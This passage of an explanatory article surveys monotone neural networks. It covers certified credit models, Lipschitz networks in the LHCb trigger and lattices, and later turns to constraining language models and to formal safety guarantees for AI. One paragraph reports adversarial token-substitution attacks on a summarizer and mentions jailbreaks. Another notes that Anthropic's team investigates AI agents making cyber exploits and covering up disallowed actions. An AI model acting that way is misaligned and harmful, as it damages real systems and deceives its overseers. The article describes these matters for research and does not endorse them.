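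Liu and colleagues could verify a two-layer network with 100 units in its first layer in under four seconds, but they consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 whole-number variables. They divide deeper networks into blocks of two layers and prove each block monotone. This proves the whole network monotone, because a chain of increasing functions is increasing, but it rules out networks that are monotone as a whole but contain blocks that are not.

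Their data on criminal records from Florida show why they want a proof. A network trained with a penalty looked monotone when they varied each of four constrained inputs separately for one person, but the predicted risk of reoffending rose when they lowered several of those inputs together. A model can therefore violate the constraint near a case even when every single-input curve through that case has the right shape.

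Hu and colleagues class this method with the penalties that do not guarantee monotonicity, as do Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. That is a fair description of the training, but a network that passes the test has been proved monotonic.

### Networks that are monotone by construction

If every weight is zero or positive and the activation never falls, the network is monotone from the start and needs no penalty or search. With ReLU, however, such a network can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, because ReLU is itself convex and adding or chaining increasing convex functions with non-negative weights keeps them convex. In a credit model, the step from nine to ten missed payments would then have to add at least as much to the log-odds as the step from none to one, but lenders usually expect the first missed payment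 to add more.

Older designs, including the NeuroDecision network in the patent application, use activations such as the logistic function, which level off at both ends. These networks can represent diminishing effects but are harder to train, because the activation's slope is nearly zero at the ends. Their output is also bounded, so they can't continue a trend far beyond the training data.

Sartor and colleagues found that ReLU works if the weights are negative instead. Two negative weights in a row cancel out, so the path stays positive, but ReLU now bends the other way: −ReLU(−x) rises until x reaches zero and then stays flat. They proved that a network of four layers with only non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function. They then removed the restriction on signs altogether. Their layer splits its weights W into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻ and computes

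W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

where σ is the activation and b a constant. As x rises, σ(x) can't fall and σ(−x) can't rise. Multiplying the second by a negative weight reverses its direction, so neither term can fall. The training program can adjust the weights freely and the network stays monotone.

This network classified 65.4 percent of Lending Club loans correctly, compared with 65.2 percent for Liu and colleagues' certified network and 63.7 percent for monotone XGBoost. The XGBoost figure matches the one Liu and colleagues published in 2020, and accuracy reflects only one cut-off, so these results are weak evidence for replacing a well-tuned boosted model.

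A lattice model is a look-up table with a value at each corner of a grid, and it interpolates between the corners. With the four values from the utilization and delinquency example, an applicant halfway between good and bad on both inputs gets log-odds of −1.9. The model is monotone if neighbouring corners are in the right order, which the training program can enforce. But a lattice with 20 inputs and two grid points per input has about a million corners, so practical versions combine many small lattices. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on the same loans, a deep lattice network had 29,949 parameters and their own network had 8,502, with nearly equal accuracy.

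### Bounded sensitivity and particle collisions

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, obtain monotonicity from a limit on how steep the network can be. They start with a network g whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ, which they ensure by limiting the size of its weights. They then add a straight line for each input in the constrained set S:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ

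The slope in each constrained input now lies between 0 and 2λ, so as the input increases, the output cannot fall and can rise only at a limited rate. ReLU is flat for negative values and would leave much of the permitted range of slopes unused, so Nolte and colleagues instead use an activation that sorts small groups of values.

The upper limit would prevent the sudden jumps in PD that Nair and colleagues object to in tree models. If the debt ratio is measured in units of 10 percentage points and λ is 0.5, a rise of one percentage point can add at most 0.1 to the log-odds, which would raise a PD of 10 percent to no more than 10.9 percent. But the model also can't reproduce a real jump in risk.

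Nolte and colleagues designed the network for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Protons collide there 40 million times a second, and the collider's experiments produce far more data than they can store. A system called the trigger selects which collisions to keep in real time and permanently discards the rest. The network looks for particles containing a beauty or charm quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before they decay.

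Physicists particularly want to keep unusual collisions, including kinds nobody has seen, which no training set can contain. Monotonicity ensures that a more extreme value of a constrained input can't lower a collision's score. The limit on steepness keeps small faults in the detector from changing the score much.

*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023) reports that these networks replaced the decision trees used in earlier data-taking, and *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) finds that they perform better than the trees. According to *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes in the LHCb topological b trigger* (2026), the physicists required the networks to be monotone in some inputs throughout the collider's third run, but in others only from 2022 to 2024.

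### Images and language

Credit scoring suits these methods because its inputs are named quantities with a meaning outside the model, and the required property can be written in one line of mathematics. The models are also small enough to check, and they have a fixed interface, taking in a row of numbers and returning a probability. The particle trigger is similar in all these respects.

Monotonicity constraints don't suit the pixel inputs of an image classifier, because a brighter pixel in one corner of a chest X-ray doesn't consistently mean more or less disease. When Liu and colleagues trained a monotone model on X-rays, they left the pixels unconstrained and constrained the patient's age and number of follow-up examinations, which came with the image.

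In a second experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, they constrained two units inside the network so that one could only push the answer towards the first digit and the other only towards the second. When they erased the pixels that most affected the first unit, a 2 looked like a 7, which suggests that the unit had learned something meaningful. But the proof covers only the step from the two units to the answer, so experiments are still needed to find out what makes a unit respond.

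Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea with text in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*. They want a model whose answers never become more permissive when someone adds a safety instruction. Words have no natural order, so they first choose directions in the model's internal state that should correspond to stronger meaning, for instance by training simple classifiers on ordered pairs of prompts. They then constrain the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately, to preserve order along these directions. They leave the attention layers, which combine information from different words, unconstrained.

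They tested this on T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, by having it summarize news articles. An attacker could replace up to five tokens (words or parts of words) in each article. With the constraint, the attack succeeded on 19 percent of articles, compared with 63 percent without it. The overlap with reference summaries fell slightly, from 25.0 to 24.2 on a standard scale of 0 to 100.

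The result is encouraging, but Cooper and colleagues state that the model as a whole is not monotone. They suggest that the constraint weakens the gradients the attack uses to choose replacements, so an attack that doesn't use gradients might do better. They also discuss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) but report results only for attacks on summaries.

Another route would be to understand a large network well enough to prove things about its parts. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards a full understanding of networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now works on monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had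 announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Proving things about a network's internal mechanisms would require a much more complete understanding of it than catching problems through monitoring does.

### Guarantees for general AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless propose formal guarantees for AI systems in general. Their programme has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to that model. A monotone credit model needs only a specification, which is an inequality, and a verifier, which can be the leaf comparison. It doesn't need a model of the world because monotonicity concerns only the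 credit model's own inputs and output.

Critics doubt that anyone can specify the desired behaviour of a general system. To write "never harm the borrower" as an inequality, someone would have to define harm and predict how a loan will affect a person's life, and a system could satisfy an incomplete definition while still causing harm. The earlier credit-scoring example gives this objection some support, because the PD rose when a borrower repaid a card and closed it, even though the model satisfied its four constraints. A specification for a general assistant will probably leave many such gaps, since even four inputs with agreed directions left one.

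Supporters can answer that a guarantee need only rule out one well-defined failure, such as a controller exceeding a safe dose, and that nobody has to trust the system that finds the proof if a simpler program can check it. This is a good answer for a component with a narrow job, but less convincing for an AI agent that can run code and contact people, because the people and systems it deals with keep changing. Lindsey lists cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, among the behaviour that Anthropic's team now investigates. Proving that an agent will do none of these things would require defining a disallowed action for every system it might reach.

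The same boundary problem arises on a small scale when a lender uses a language model to read bank statements and a monotone boosted model to score the results. The guarantee covers only how the boosted model's score responds to its inputs, so if the language model overlooks a missed payment, the boosted model will correctly apply its constraint to the wrong count. Intuit's lending model already depended on a step like this to categorise applicants' bank transactions.
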